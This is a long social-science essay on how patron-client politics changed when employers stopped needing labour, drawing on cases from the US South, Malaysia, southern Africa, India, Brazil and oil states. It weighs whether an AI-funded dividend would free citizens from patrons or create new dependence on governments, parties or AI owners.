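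Other research suggests that planters dropped their loyalty to their workers about as soon as it stopped being profitable. In the 1930s, well before the mechanical picker, the Agricultural Adjustment Act paid farmers to grow less cotton. *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* finds that this programme played a significant part in displacing both black and white sharecroppers, even though its terms forbade landowners to get rid of them. When the picker did arrive, according to Heinicke and Grove, southern social institutions did little to slow its spread.

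The claim about politics is harder to test because the civil rights movement grew in the same years, and millions of black southerners moved north, where they could vote. Congress might have expanded welfare even if planters had still needed pickers. Racism or the difficulty of collecting contributions from farms could also help explain the exclusion of farm workers in 1935. The claim that paternalism served planters' business interests seems to me stronger than the political one.

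Few black southerners could vote before 1965, so local politicians had little reason to court them once planters no longer needed their work. A great many moved away. Planters would once have tried to stop them, but by the 1960s they lost nothing by letting them go.

The southern case offers some hope about AI, because employers who have replaced their workers no longer have to worry that a basic income would make it easier for workers to turn down jobs. But federal welfare cost the planters very little, since taxpayers across the country paid for it. AI owners would have to pay for most of a basic income themselves, which would give them a new reason to oppose it.

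### Malaysia: gifts dry up and party aid continues

James Scott observed both kinds of patronage, for labor and for votes, in a single village. In 1978, he went to live in a rice-farming village of about seventy households in Kedah, in north-western Malaysia, which he called Sedaka. Farmers there had begun growing two crops a year in 1972, and combine harvesters arrived in 1976. Scott reports in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) that the machines eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless laborers.

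Before combine harvesters, larger farmers needed their poorer neighbours to cut and thresh the rice. After the harvest, they gave these workers grain on top of their wages, often as *zakat*, the Islamic tithe, and they also gave alms and held feasts. This was a religious duty, but it also helped farmers find workers when the crop was ripe. Farmers who hired a combine had no harvest workers to reward, and they gave less.

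Rich and poor in Sedaka still agreed that the rich ought to be generous, but they argued about who counted as rich, who was stingy and who was too lazy to deserve help. The poor used gossip and rude nicknames to shame people into giving, and Scott reads this partly as an attempt to keep their place in the community.

They also tried to stop the machines. Farmers still needed teams of women to transplant rice seedlings by hand, the one kind of labor the combines couldn't replace, and some of these teams tried refusing to plant for farmers who hired combines. But farmers could bring in other women to plant, and the boycott collapsed. Matilde's clients would have faced the same difficulty if they had tried to boycott her rallies.

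Afterwards, poor villagers told Scott that protest made no difference. He warns against taking this as approval. They had tried, failed and adapted, and they spoke much more angrily among themselves than in front of the rich. Nobody brought up land reform, for example, because no party had proposed it, but almost everyone was enthusiastic when Scott asked about it. A survey that finds people content with an AI dividend might similarly miss their anger and their support for changes nobody has proposed, particularly if they think that whoever pays them can read their answers.

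Scott's book describes how weak people resist quietly, by dragging their feet, pretending not to understand, pilfering or running away. Some of these methods work only against someone who needs their labor. Working slowly, for example, doesn't hurt a farmer who harvests with a combine. People can still pilfer, sabotage and gossip, but gossip hurts only those who care what their poor neighbors think, and the owner of a distant data center probably wouldn't.

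The ruling party, UMNO, controlled the committee that distributed government aid in the village. When money came for a village improvement scheme, the committee gave the building materials overwhelmingly to UMNO supporters. Families who backed the opposition Islamic party, PAS, mostly got none, even if they were poor. Well-off villagers led UMNO's local branch. People like them had stopped making gifts as employers, but they still handed out favours as politicians because they wanted poor families' votes, even though they no longer needed their labor.

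The practice continued after Scott's fieldwork. In *The many forms of vote-buying* (2010), the journalist Gan Pei Ling asked whether the alms, land titles and welfare payments that parties gave out during Malaysian by-elections were simply inducements. She noted that PAS, which accused the government of vote-buying, was guilty of it too.

### Southern Africa: looking for someone to depend on

The anthropologist James Ferguson (2013) points out in *Declarations of dependence* that dependence was the foundation of political life in much of southern Africa. Liberal thinkers, by contrast, have usually regarded dependence as the opposite of freedom. In nineteenth-century southern Africa, land was plentiful and people were scarce, so chiefs competed for followers, and someone who disliked one chief could often join another. Later, the region's mines and farms needed enormous numbers of workers.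 Dependence on a chief or an employer was unequal, but chiefs and employers wanted the people who depended on them.

Today, many more people are looking for work than there are jobs. Ferguson describes people who respond by seeking someone to depend on. Ferguson thinks this is reasonable because the main danger they face is now that nobody has any use for them, where before it was that a powerful person would use them. A liberal observer may still find their response embarrassing, as if they wanted to return to paternalism. Torre begins his study of Argentina with a similar remark by the economist Joan Robinson, that being exploited by capitalists is miserable but not being exploited at all is much worse.

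The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that people in seventeenth-century England widely saw wage labor, like begging, as making one person dependent on another. Presumably, the chance of getting another job elsewhere is what makes a wage feel like independence.

State grants have become one of the main substitutes for wages. By the mid-2010s, South Africa's grants reached 30 percent of its population, according to BIEN's review of Ferguson's *Give a Man a Fish*. They went mostly to the elderly, women and their children, and disabled people. Many others lived on what relatives shared with them. Devpolicy's *Social welfare schemes* (2015) explains that Ferguson doesn't consider this lazy. He thinks millions of poor people already live by distribution, through relationships that take effort to maintain, and that governments should build on this with universal cash grants.

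Several anthropologists replied to Ferguson's article in the journal that published it. Alpa Shah called her reply "The anti-politics of 'Declarations of dependence'", a play on *The Anti-Politics Machine*, Ferguson's earlier book accusing aid agencies of treating poverty as a technical problem. The worry is that if scholars defend poor people's search for a better patron, they may lose sight of the inequality that makes them need one. Rossi (2016), in *Dependence, unfreedom and slavery in Africa*, doubts some of the benefits that Ferguson expects from cash grants, and wants scholars to study dependence together with slavery and other forms of unfreedom. Historically, some people chose to attach themselves to a powerful man because the alternative was hunger or capture, so their choice is better evidence of how bad the alternatives were than of any merit in having a master.

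Ferguson and his critics both have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. Ferguson explains why people without work might want a patron, while his critics explain why that doesn't make the arrangement fair. Neither side shows that patrons would accept people without work as clients.

South Africans can vote, which may be part of why the grants grew so large. But the grants are programmatic benefits, which makes them closer to rights than to patronage. An unemployed man of working age with no disability and no child in his care had little claim on the system BIEN describes, and would have had to find a relative or an employer to depend on.

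### Which ties survived?

Patronage that employers offered in exchange for labor faded in both cases we can follow closely. Planters in the American South gave up paternalism when they no longer needed pickers, and farmers in Sedaka cut back their gifts when they no longer needed harvesters. Patronage in exchange for votes survived in Sedaka and grew in Argentina. We can't tell whether it would have survived in the American South, because most of the displaced black workers had no vote to exchange.

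South Africa complicates the pattern because poor people there had votes but little work, and the national grants were largely programmatic. The vote may therefore help protect people from exclusion, the worst of the three outcomes described earlier, without determining whether they get clientelism or rights. Which of those they get seems to depend on how much discretion politicians have. Levitsky, drawing on the political scientist Martin Shefter, says a party can build itself on patronage only if it holds public office and the state lacks both an independent civil service and a strong body of citizens who insist on general rules. Labor parties in Western Europe also lost much of their industrial working class. Most of them used the mass media and new issues to pursue white-collar voters, and didn't need a broker like Matilde in every neighbourhood.

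Four cases can't show how often labor demand and patronage change together. They are included because someone had already noticed both changing, and a place where only one changed would be less likely to have a book written about it. The cases also range in scale from seventy households to a whole region of Africa. In Argentina, clientelism was common in the less industrial provinces long before urban unions declined, so the loss of factory work can't have been its only cause.

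In every case, workers were still in demand somewhere else, which is the biggest difference from an AI economy. A cotton picker who lost his place in Mississippi could take a train to Chicago, where factories were hiring and a political machine wanted his vote. The taxes that paid for federal welfare came largely from other people's work. If AI did most of the work everywhere, the factories in Chicago wouldn't be hiring either, and he would have only his vote to bargain with.

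## Does a secure income free people from patrons?

Coca went to Matilde's rallies partly because she knew she would need medicine again. With a steady income from another source, she could have bought the medicine and stayed at home. An AI dividend might give everyone that choice, provided it kept arriving in the bad months. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by giving poor people water tanks, business grants or monthly payments and studying how they then dealt with politicians.

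### Why a patron may prefer people to be insecure

Poor people often use a patron as insurance. They support him in ordinary years, and he helps when someone falls ill or the crop fails. Anderson, Francois and Kotwal (2015), in *Clientelism in Indian Villages*, found this exchange in villages in Maharashtra, even though elections there were freely contested and the votes were counted honestly.

Many of the patrons were landowners from the Maratha caste, which has long dominated the state. *One Kind of Democracy* (Anderson, Francois and colleagues, 2015) draws on the same survey, of about 9,000 households in 300 villages, to explain what each side gained. A labourer could ask a landlord for money for a wedding or an illness, and the landlord might use connections to get the labourer a bank loan or a hospital bed. In return, labourers voted for the landlords, who then used the village council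 to keep out a public scheme that would have given the labourers another source of income.

The scheme, a forerunner of India's national employment guarantee, promised paid work to anyone who wanted it. Higher levels of government paid for it and the councils only had to organise it, yet it operated in just 20 percent of the villages. It was about 8 percent less common where Marathas owned the most land. Daily wages in those villages were 8 to 10 percent lower than in villages where a less privileged caste owned the most land, and farm profits were higher. Landlords had good reason to object, since a labourer who can get public work can turn down a low wage. A local farmer and activist described a belt of villages where Maratha farmers had stopped the government from building roads because they didn't want the government to hire their workers.

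People in these villages did not seem resentful. They were more likely than people elsewhere to say they could trust others and that large landowners wouldn't cheat them. Anderson and colleagues think the poor value help in an emergency so highly that they will give up a lot in the long run to be sure of it.

Because land wasn't assigned to castes at random, some other difference between the villages could explain part of the gap. But Anderson and colleagues checked whether Maratha landlords were better at governing. Villages with Maratha landlords had no more public goods than others and used less government anti-poverty money.

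An AI owner who needed no labourers, like a planter with a mechanical picker, wouldn't mind if a public income raised wages. But a politician who wins votes by helping people in emergencies would still lose a way to win votes if people could manage without that help.

In their *Online Appendix for “Vulnerability and Clientelism”*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues turn this account into a model that shows which kind of income weakens the tie. In simplified form, a voter accepts a patron's offer if

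r × [u(y + s) − u(y)] ≥ k,

where r is the chance of a bad year, y is her own income in a bad year, s is the help the patron promises, and u is how much a given income is worth to her. On the other side, k is what she gives up by backing him, mainly the better public services that his opponents would provide.

As an invented example, suppose one year in five is bad, k is 0.2, and u is the square root of income, so extra money matters most to people who have little. If she has 16 of her own in a bad year, a promise of 9 is enough, because the square root of 25 is one more than the square root of 16. If she has 100 of her own, she needs a promise of 21 to gain as much. If letting her down would cost the patron only 15, she can trust him to pay 9 but not 21.

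The formula leaves out her income in good years because she has it no matter how she votes. Higher pay that vanished in a crisis would therefore leave her tie to the patron as strong as before. *Informal work, risk, and clientelism*, a study of 223 slums across India, similarly argues that risky work gives people a reason to seek patrons that is separate from their low pay.

### What happened when households got their own water

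Bobonis and colleagues tested the insurance idea in Brazil's Northeast. They worked with a non-governmental organisation that builds cisterns, concrete tanks that hold up to 16,000 litres of roof rainwater or trucked water. Each cost about $1,000 to build and was free to the household. Local politicians had no say in who received one.

The study covered 1,308 rural households without piped drinking water, in 425 neighbourhood clusters across 40 municipalities. In late 2011, a lottery assigned 189 clusters to receive cisterns and 236 to receive nothing from the project. Construction of the cisterns began in January 2012, and the region elected its mayors and councillors that October, during its worst drought in fifty years.

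Across the election year and the year after, 17.7 percent of people in the control group asked a politician for a private benefit. The cisterns reduced that share by 3.0 percentage points, or 17 percent. The drop was about the same in both years, and it was still 2.7 points when Bobonis and colleagues left out requests for water. A family that spends less effort and money on water presumably has more left for medicine. People in the cistern group also reported better health and fewer symptoms of depression.

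Almost all of the drop came from people who had talked to a local politician at least monthly before the campaign began, whom Bobonis and colleagues treat as likely clients. Their rate of requests was 10.9 percentage points lower than the 28.5 percent among similar people in the control group. For everyone else, the change was indistinguishable from zero. Likely clients still made requests at more than half the control group's rate, so the cisterns weakened these ties but did not end them.

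Bobonis and colleagues measured the effect on secret votes without knowing how any one person voted. They could do this because Brazilian authorities assign each voter to a particular electronic voting machine and publish the totals for every machine. For example, two machines in the same school might each serve six people from the study. Because a lottery decided which clusters got cisterns, four of the six at the first machine might live in winning clusters, but only one of the six at the second. If the first machine records fewer votes for the mayor, and the same pattern appears across many schools, the cisterns are the likely cause.

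They compared 909 voting machines in the 21 municipalities where the mayor was running again. Each additional person whom the lottery assigned to the cistern group reduced the mayor's total by about 0.101 votes, which means that person's probability of voting for the mayor fell by 10.1 percentage points. Challengers gained almost exactly as much, and turnout did not change. In a larger sample of 39 municipalities, which included places where someone else from the mayor's group ran, the fall was 7.6 points.

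That is a surprisingly large effect for a water tank, and the estimate is imprecise. A typical voting machine recorded about 260 valid votes for mayor, so Bobonis and colleagues were trying to detect differences of a fraction of a vote. The main estimate has a standard error of 5.8 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. They also had to adjust for relatives and neighbours who might have shared the water or changed their votes too, because otherwise they would have attributed several people's votes to one person. But only 67.5 percent of the winning households had a cistern by the end of 2012, and 20.2 percent of the control group had got one some other way. Owning a cistern therefore probably had a larger effect than winning one in the lottery.

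The cisterns affected votes more than requests. Bobonis and colleagues explain this by comparing votes to insurance premiums and requests to claims. People vote at every election but make requests only when something goes wrong, just as policyholders pay premiums regularly but file claims only after a loss. The surveys gave little support to other explanations. Politicians visited cistern households as often as others, and people with cisterns didn't think the mayor any less honest or competent.

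Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023), in *A Comment on “Vulnerability and Clientelism” (2022)*, reran the analysis and reproduced all the main results. They were less sure about the result for likely clients, because the effect specific to clients was no longer statistically significant when they defined a client as someone who talks to politicians at least weekly rather than at least monthly. In their *Response to “A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)”* (2023), Bobonis and colleagues objected that this definition moves people with monthly contact into the comparison group, although many of them may be clients. When they analyzed the two groups separately, requests fell by 16.3 points among people with monthly contact and by 7.5 points among those with weekly or more frequent contact, though the second figure narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Ma and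 colleagues found the reply convincing.

This is puzzling, because one would expect the biggest effect among people with the most contact. The difference between the two groups could be chance. Or perhaps the second group contains more people like Lucía, whose friendship with Matilde, pension and husband's job would have continued after she got a water tank. Either way, the evidence that cisterns reduced requests and votes for mayors is stronger than the evidence about which people they freed.

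### Giving people money instead

In 2008, Uganda's government gave one-off grants to 265 groups of young people, picked by lottery from 535 groups that had applied for money to start a trade such as carpentry or tailoring. The grants averaged $382 a person, about a year's income for a typical applicant. After four years, recipients were earning 38 percent more than the control group.

The working paper *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2017) found that the program earned the ruling party no gratitude from recipients. In the control group, 88 percent said they had voted to re-elect President Yoweri Museveni in 2011, and the share among recipients was 4 percentage points lower. Recipients were also more likely to have joined the opposition or worked for it, at about 7 percent compared with 4 percent of the control group.

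The grants changed what people did in public but had no detectable effect on which party they said they preferred. This makes sense if recipients had long sympathised with the opposition and were now financially secure enough to show it. However, Blattman and colleagues did not design the experiment to study politics, and they relied on people's own reports of how they voted. The published version, *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018), describes the shift to the opposition as slight. It lists financial independence as one possible cause, alongside group membership and confusion over who had paid for the programme.

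Bolsa Família, which Brazil's federal government created in 2003, is closer to an AI dividend than a one-time cistern or business grant is, because it pays poor families every month, on conditions such as sending their children to school. According to Frey (2019), in *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement*, the programme reduced mayors' incumbency advantage and weakened support for clientelistic parties. Elections also became more competitive and drew better candidates. Frey attributes these effects to the money bypassing local intermediaries. Mayors responded by spending more on redistribution, which was far better for the poor than the landlords' response in Maharashtra.

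Frey compared municipalities, so the people who changed their votes might not have been the ones receiving the money. Phillips (2025), in *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence*, therefore compared recipients in 27 north-eastern municipalities with people who qualified but were still on the waiting list. Recipients were more likely to say they would reject an offer to buy their vote, but they voted no differently from people on the list. Instead, recipients and non-recipients alike turned against the local incumbents as more people in their municipality received Bolsa Família.

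Phillips thinks this happened because opposing a powerful mayor requires coordination. If most people support the mayor, a voter who opposes him runs a risk and achieves nothing. If many neighbours have an income the mayor can't take away, the voter can expect others to oppose him too. A hundred clients of one broker would have the same difficulty boycotting a rally, so paying all of them might help where paying only one would not help much. Phillips has some preliminary evidence for this from a survey experiment in which people expected recipients to reject clientelism more often in places with wider coverage.

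This doesn't fit neatly with the cistern experiment, in which a few households in each municipality appear to have changed their votes without waiting for anyone else. That study assigned cisterns by lottery, which gives a cleaner comparison than a waiting list. The benefits also differed. Phillips notes that people with a basic income may still need local politicians for health care, schools or clean water, and a cistern supplied clean water directly.

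### Do people become loyal to whoever pays them?

Cash from the national government might free people from the mayor but tie them to the president. The best-known evidence comes from Mexico, where a lottery decided which villages would enter a cash-transfer programme. According to a summary by Blattman and colleagues, Ana De La O reported in 2013 that the villages that entered had 7 percent higher turnout and a 9 percent higher vote share for the incumbent party. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera replied that the effect came mainly from more people registering to vote, not from higher turnout among registered voters. Their own study of a large Mexican health programme, which every party supported, found little effect on turnout or vote shares. In 2020, by Phillips's account, they stressed that voters have no rational reason to base their choice on a benefit they will receive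 however they vote, especially when all parties back it.

Reviewers of the wider evidence disagree too. Blattman and colleagues mention a concern that studies finding no effect are less likely to be published, but Phillips cites a 2021 meta-analysis that found consistent electoral effects and no sign of this bias. Ahmad found in *Transfers and the rise of Hindu nationalism in India* that village development funds did not change the governing party's vote share in India's largest state. Phillips found that Bolsa Família had no effect on national voting, although several earlier studies had found that it helped the president's party.

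Even if De La O is right, this wouldn't be clientelism, because the villagers could have voted for the opposition and kept their payments. Voters may also punish a government for cutting benefits. Baumgartner's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* reports that in Brazil, larger benefits brought incumbents little lasting reward, but losses appear to have reduced their vote. A government that cut everyone's AI dividend might therefore lose votes at the next election, but it would risk far less by cutting off a few thousand critics.

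Politicians may have an electoral reason to prefer benefits that they can withhold from particular people. Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?*, surveyed rural households in West Bengal, India. People said they had gained both from local public goods and from welfare benefits that officials could deny to individual households, but only the welfare benefits won votes.

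A payment with clear rules can also look like a favour. Kerler and Araujo (2025), in *Distributive politics and asymmetric participation*, studied an unconditional cash benefit in Brazil, which they call the largest programme of its kind in Latin America. They argue that people who can't see how officials apply the rules may mistake even an entirely rule-based benefit for clientelism. Supporters of the incumbent who provided the benefit did more than others to signal their loyalty to the party. People who aren't sure that a payment is unconditional may see displaying a party sticker as an easy way to protect it.

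### Benefits that bind

Welfare can also have the opposite effect from the cisterns. In Hungary and Romania, the political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young found officials threatening to withdraw workfare places and welfare benefits to influence how people voted. A villager with a workfare place may be better off than one without, but an official can threaten to take it away.

The enforcement formula from earlier explains why a cistern and a workfare place affect a patron's power differently. A client with a cistern is better off if her patron cuts her off than she would be without one. A workfare place benefits her only until she is cut off, so it gives her more to lose. As with Chile's landlords, threatening to take it away also costs the official almost nothing extra.

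Whether a benefit frees people from patrons or binds them to patrons seems to depend on three things: whether people control the underlying asset or only receive what it yields, whether anyone can stop the benefit later, and whether anyone can choose whose benefit to stop.

| Benefit | Can someone stop it later? | Can they choose whose to stop? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cistern in Brazil | No, the household keeps it | No | Fewer requests to politicians and fewer votes for mayors |
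| Business grant in Uganda | No, the group has the money | No | Slightly more support for the opposition |
| Bolsa Família | Yes, the federal government can | Mayors have little say | Local incumbents lost support as coverage grew |
| A landlord's help in Maharashtra | Yes | Yes | Labourers voted for landlords |
| Workfare and welfare in Hungary and Romania | Yes | Yes | Officials used threats to influence votes |

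The cases differ in many other ways, so the table can't prove that these features caused the results. Still, it suggests that the power to revoke a benefit doesn't by itself create a patron. The federal government could end Bolsa Família, but a mayor couldn't easily use it to punish one family. Local officials do help check whether families meet the conditions, which gives them some room to be stricter with some families than with others.

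Ownership helps because it makes a benefit hard to revoke. To take back a cistern, a mayor would have to send someone to break up the concrete. But owners may still depend on others for what they need to use their property. In 2012, households in the cistern group got about 4,000 litres of water from trucks in the driest places and 1,750 litres in the wettest. If a politician had controlled the trucks, he would have kept some of his power over people with cisterns. Similarly, the owner of a household robot might still depend on the company that supplied its software.

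### From a cistern to a monthly payment

The cistern experiment is good evidence for one hope for an AI dividend, that people with something reliable to fall back on will ask politicians for less. They may also feel freer to vote against them. But the experiment doesn't show how people behave towards whoever provides the help. A foreign development agency paid for the cisterns and a non-governmental organisation built them. Neither had anything to withhold afterwards, whereas whoever pays a monthly dividend could withhold the next payment.

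The households also kept their other income. In a society with little paid work, an AI dividend would have to replace most of that income. Suppose a family lives on a dividend of 100 a month and sometimes needs another 10 for medicine. If the dividend rises to 110, the family no longer needs help from someone nearby like Matilde, who could have withheld only the 10. But it would then depend for all 110 on whoever controls the dividend, probably someone it will never meet, and could lose the whole amount by offending them.

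Politicians would also react differently to a dividend that reached the whole population, because every mayor would notice it. The project built an average of 14 cisterns per municipality, where the average population was 49,000, so no mayor had reason to change strategy. Faced with a dividend, some might compete by offering better services, as Frey found in Brazil, and others might try to block the payment, as landlords did with public work in Maharashtra. Phillips expects local politicians to move their favours to whatever they still control. If everyone had enough money for food, that might be hospital beds or housing. The experiment also can't show how this contest would develop over many years, because 65.3 percent of the control households had their own cisterns by late 2013, after the federal government expanded its funding.

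A dividend would be more like a cistern if people owned the assets that produced it. But at a return of 4 percent a year, an income of $12,000 requires $300,000 of capital per person, three hundred times the cost of a cistern. People could also lose such an asset through a bad investment or sell it in an emergency, which is hard to do with a concrete tank half buried in the yard.

Bolsa Família is a better guide to a monthly government dividend. It weakened mayors because the money came from the federal government, which they didn't control. But only the courts and the next election protected recipients from the federal government itself. If the national government wanted clients of its own, a national AI dividend would give it the leverage over recipients that Bolsa Família took from mayors.

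## Who could become the patron?

Luis Fernando Medina and Susan Stokes distinguished two kinds of patron in a 2007 chapter that Hicken summarises. A patron with an economic monopoly controls resources that don't depend on the election result, while one with a political monopoly controls resources that come with public office. A Chilean landlord kept his estate whoever won an election. Matilde, by contrast, got Coca's medicine from a town hall that her party controlled. If the Peronists had lost the municipality, she would have had much less to give, and Coca would have had little reason to attend her rallies.

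The difference matters to a client who is deciding how to vote. In a simplified form of the enforcement game, she complies if

w × p × L ≥ c,

where w is the chance that the patron will still control the benefit after the election, p is the chance that the patron catches her if she votes the other way, L is what she would then lose, and c is what she gives up by voting against her preference. Suppose p is 0.1, L is 40 and c is 2. For a landlord, w is 1, so the left side is 4 and she complies. A party that she thinks has a 90 percent chance of winning can control her vote too. But if she puts its chance at 40 percent, the left side is only 1.6, and she votes as she likes.

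A party's hold on its clients depends partly on whether they expect it to win. If enough of them expect it to lose, they stop complying and it loses, though no client can bring this about alone. To free themselves from an owner, voters would instead have to elect a government willing to tax, regulate or expropriate the owner, as Chilean governments did to many landlords in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

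The table compares four possible patrons in an economy where AI does most of the work. Most of the entries are inferences.

| Candidate | What it controls | What it would want from citizens | After an election defeat | How people could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government living on AI revenue | Income from taxing or owning AI; police and courts | Obedience and public order | The state keeps the income, under new leaders | Emigrate, if another country will take them |
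| A governing party | The same income, while in office | Votes, turnout and campaign work | It loses nearly everything | Back a rival, if enough others do too |
| An employer | Jobs and wages | Support for friendly politicians and laws | It keeps the firm | Find another job |
| An AI company or its owner | Models, computing hardware and profits | Support for permits, low taxes and light regulation | It keeps the business, unless new laws take it away | Switch to a competitor, if one offers the same thing |

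### Governments that live on oil

No state depends on AI revenue yet, so the closest evidence comes from oil states. The idea of the rentier state goes back to a 1970 study by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. A ruler with enough oil money can keep taxes low and spend heavily on patronage, and so needs the public's consent less. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption.

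Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed. Oil producers differ from other countries in many lasting ways, so comparing the two groups may lead researchers to attribute the effects of those differences to oil. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. Haber and Menaldo found no such tendency, and in many of their tests, greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

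Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800. Haber and Menaldo had found the expected pattern in only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources, and the opposite in 19. But many countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, with or without oil, so oil producers have to be compared with other countries over the same period. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

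Oil seems to have protected autocrats only once they had the money themselves, which would explain why it began to matter around 1980. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts or nationalised the industry. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove this explanation because the records of nationalisation aren't reliable enough.

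Their case is the stronger one because of the comparison with other countries, but the effect they estimate is modest. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of a hundred over five years. When they date the change to 1984 instead of 1980, the drop is 4.7 points. They think both numbers are too low, because other studies find that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

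That last finding is mildly reassuring about AI, since a rich democracy with AI revenue would not start out as an autocracy. The timing is less reassuring, because income from AI goes mainly to companies, as income from oil once did. A government that took over most of it to pay an AI dividend would be in roughly the position that oil states reached in the 1970s. It might have good reasons for doing so, and leaving the money with the companies wouldn't give citizens any power either. But taking over the income would also turn the government into a rentier state. Andersen and Ross also warn that the causes of democracy can change from one era to the next. A pattern from the age of oil might therefore not hold for AI.

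Kuwait was once a favourite counterexample. In *Kuwait* (2008), al Khouri points out that oil supplied 93 percent of government revenue, yet turnout in that year's parliamentary election was 70 percent and members of parliament questioned ministers about corruption. He suggests that money had made repression less necessary, but acknowledges that the ruling family had the final say. In May 2024, the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis had a real political voice but had no way to make the ruler preserve it.

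### Why brokers flourish in the Gulf

Citizens may still rely on brokers in a state rich enough to provide for everyone. *The sociology of the Gulf rentier systems* (Hertog, 2010) describes this in the Gulf countries, which its subtitle calls "societies of intermediaries". As Gulf governments grew, citizens needed ever more permits, jobs, loans and plots of land from them, and the easiest way to get these was often through a relative or acquaintance in the right office. The Arabic word for such a connection is *wasta*. Governments also gave citizens things they could resell, such as the right to sponsor foreign workers or to act as the local agent of a foreign firm.

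Unlike Matilde, most of these brokers don't need to deliver votes, because Gulf rulers don't depend on elections. They offer access, and clients may give them money, loyalty or favours in return. By the contingency test, much of this is closer to corruption or ordinary favouritism than to clientelism. It still suggests that an AI dividend wouldn't do away with brokers if people needed officials' approval for housing, medical treatment or computing time.

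Gulf rulers also have less freedom in spending their wealth than its size suggests. Hertog told the online magazine Jadaliyya that ruling elites often have great freedom over oil money at first but soon become bound by obligations to distribute it, perhaps most of all in authoritarian systems. Once a large part of the population has a state job or a subsidy, taking it away from everybody is dangerous. A government that had paid an AI dividend for twenty years might also be unable to abolish it. That would protect citizens as a group, but the government could still cut off individual dissidents.

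Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names it with Botswana as a resource-rich economy that did better than most. Norway had competitive elections, a professional civil service and an income tax long before companies found large amounts of oil in 1969. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and a fiscal rule limits what it spends from the fund to the expected return, currently about 3 percent a year. The money goes into the ordinary budget, which parliament debates. Unlike Alaska, Norway doesn't send people a yearly dividend, so there is no separate payment that an official could stop.

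Norway's strong institutions have withstood a great deal of oil money, but most Norwegian adults work and the state taxes their wages, so the government also needs its people's labor. We therefore can't infer from Norway how long such institutions would last if that need disappeared, or that a fund like Norway's would be enough for an AI economy.

### Governing parties

A country's income from AI would outlast any one party's time in office, so a party that wanted to keep control of the money would have to keep winning. Some parties have kept winning for decades without much violence, including Mexico's PRI and Malaysia's UMNO, whose village committee in Sedaka gave building materials to its own supporters. Trantidis (2011) tries to explain how parties do this in *The micro-foundations of one-party hegemony*.

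Where the state hands out much of the credit, subsidies, licences and jobs, a great many people seek favours from a few politicians. The politicians can choose among would-be clients and demand more in return for a favour. Only a few economically powerful clients can negotiate.

Favours also help a party to organise. Most people who agree with a party would rather leave the campaigning to others. A party in office can reward those who take part and exclude those who don't, while its opponents can offer little except promises. Trantidis thinks this is why opposition parties in such countries stay weak even when voters have many grievances. The argument is theoretical, and popular policies could also keep a party in power. But an AI dividend would make a governing party's position stronger than the PRI's was. Most of the PRI's voters also had farms or jobs, whereas people without work might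 depend on the state for nearly all their income.

Rich countries have had two defences against patron-client politics, and AI revenue could weaken both. As Hicken explains, favours become more expensive as incomes rise, and middle-class taxpayers object to paying for favours to other people. If most citizens lived on a modest dividend, a small supplement might matter to them again. And if taxes on AI companies funded the favours, few voters would think they were paying for them. The companies would presumably object, but they would command far fewer votes than middle-class taxpayers do.

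Competition between parties is often a third defence, though not a dependable one. Most scholars Hicken reviews expect close elections to push politicians towards policies with wide appeal, but Lindberg and Morrison found that in Africa, more voters gave clientelist reasons for their choice in more competitive districts. If parties already win votes with favours, a closer race may lead them to offer more. Clients could at least play one party against the other, as the unemployed in Argentina did with brokers and protest groups.

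A political monopoly can end suddenly, as it did in Botswana. One party won every election there from independence in 1966 until 2024, when it lost most of its seats and left office during a slump in the diamond trade, the country's main source of wealth. An AI owner who suffered a similar election defeat would still own the computers.

### Employers

Employers can act as patrons, and they often act as brokers for a more powerful patron. For *Political Machines at Work* (2014), Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi surveyed Russian employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election. Just under a quarter of employers had tried to mobilise their workers politically. Firms did this more often if the government had leverage over them, for example because they relied on state money or couldn't move their assets elsewhere. Employers focused on the workers who depended on them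 most.

In Russia, the government could pressure firms because it could hurt them, and firms could pressure workers for the same reason. Managers are well placed to be brokers because they see their workers every day and already pay them. In a later study, the same three researchers gave people in Russia and Venezuela descriptions of appeals to vote. An appeal from an employer was more persuasive than one from a party activist.

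American employers do something similar for their own reasons. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez reports in *Politics at Work* (2018) that about one in four American workers had heard from their employer about politics. Many of these messages were mild, such as a reminder to register to vote or an explanation of how a bill would affect the industry. Such a message isn't clientelism if workers can safely ignore it. But workers who worried about losing their jobs were more likely to do what their employer asked.

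It can be hard to tell whether people attend a rally voluntarily. In August 2012, the coal company Murray Energy closed an Ohio mine for the day, without pay, while the presidential candidate Mitt Romney spoke there with miners standing behind him. An executive later said that attendance had been mandatory but that nobody had been forced to attend. Coca likewise felt she had to go to Matilde's rallies, though nobody had ordered her to.

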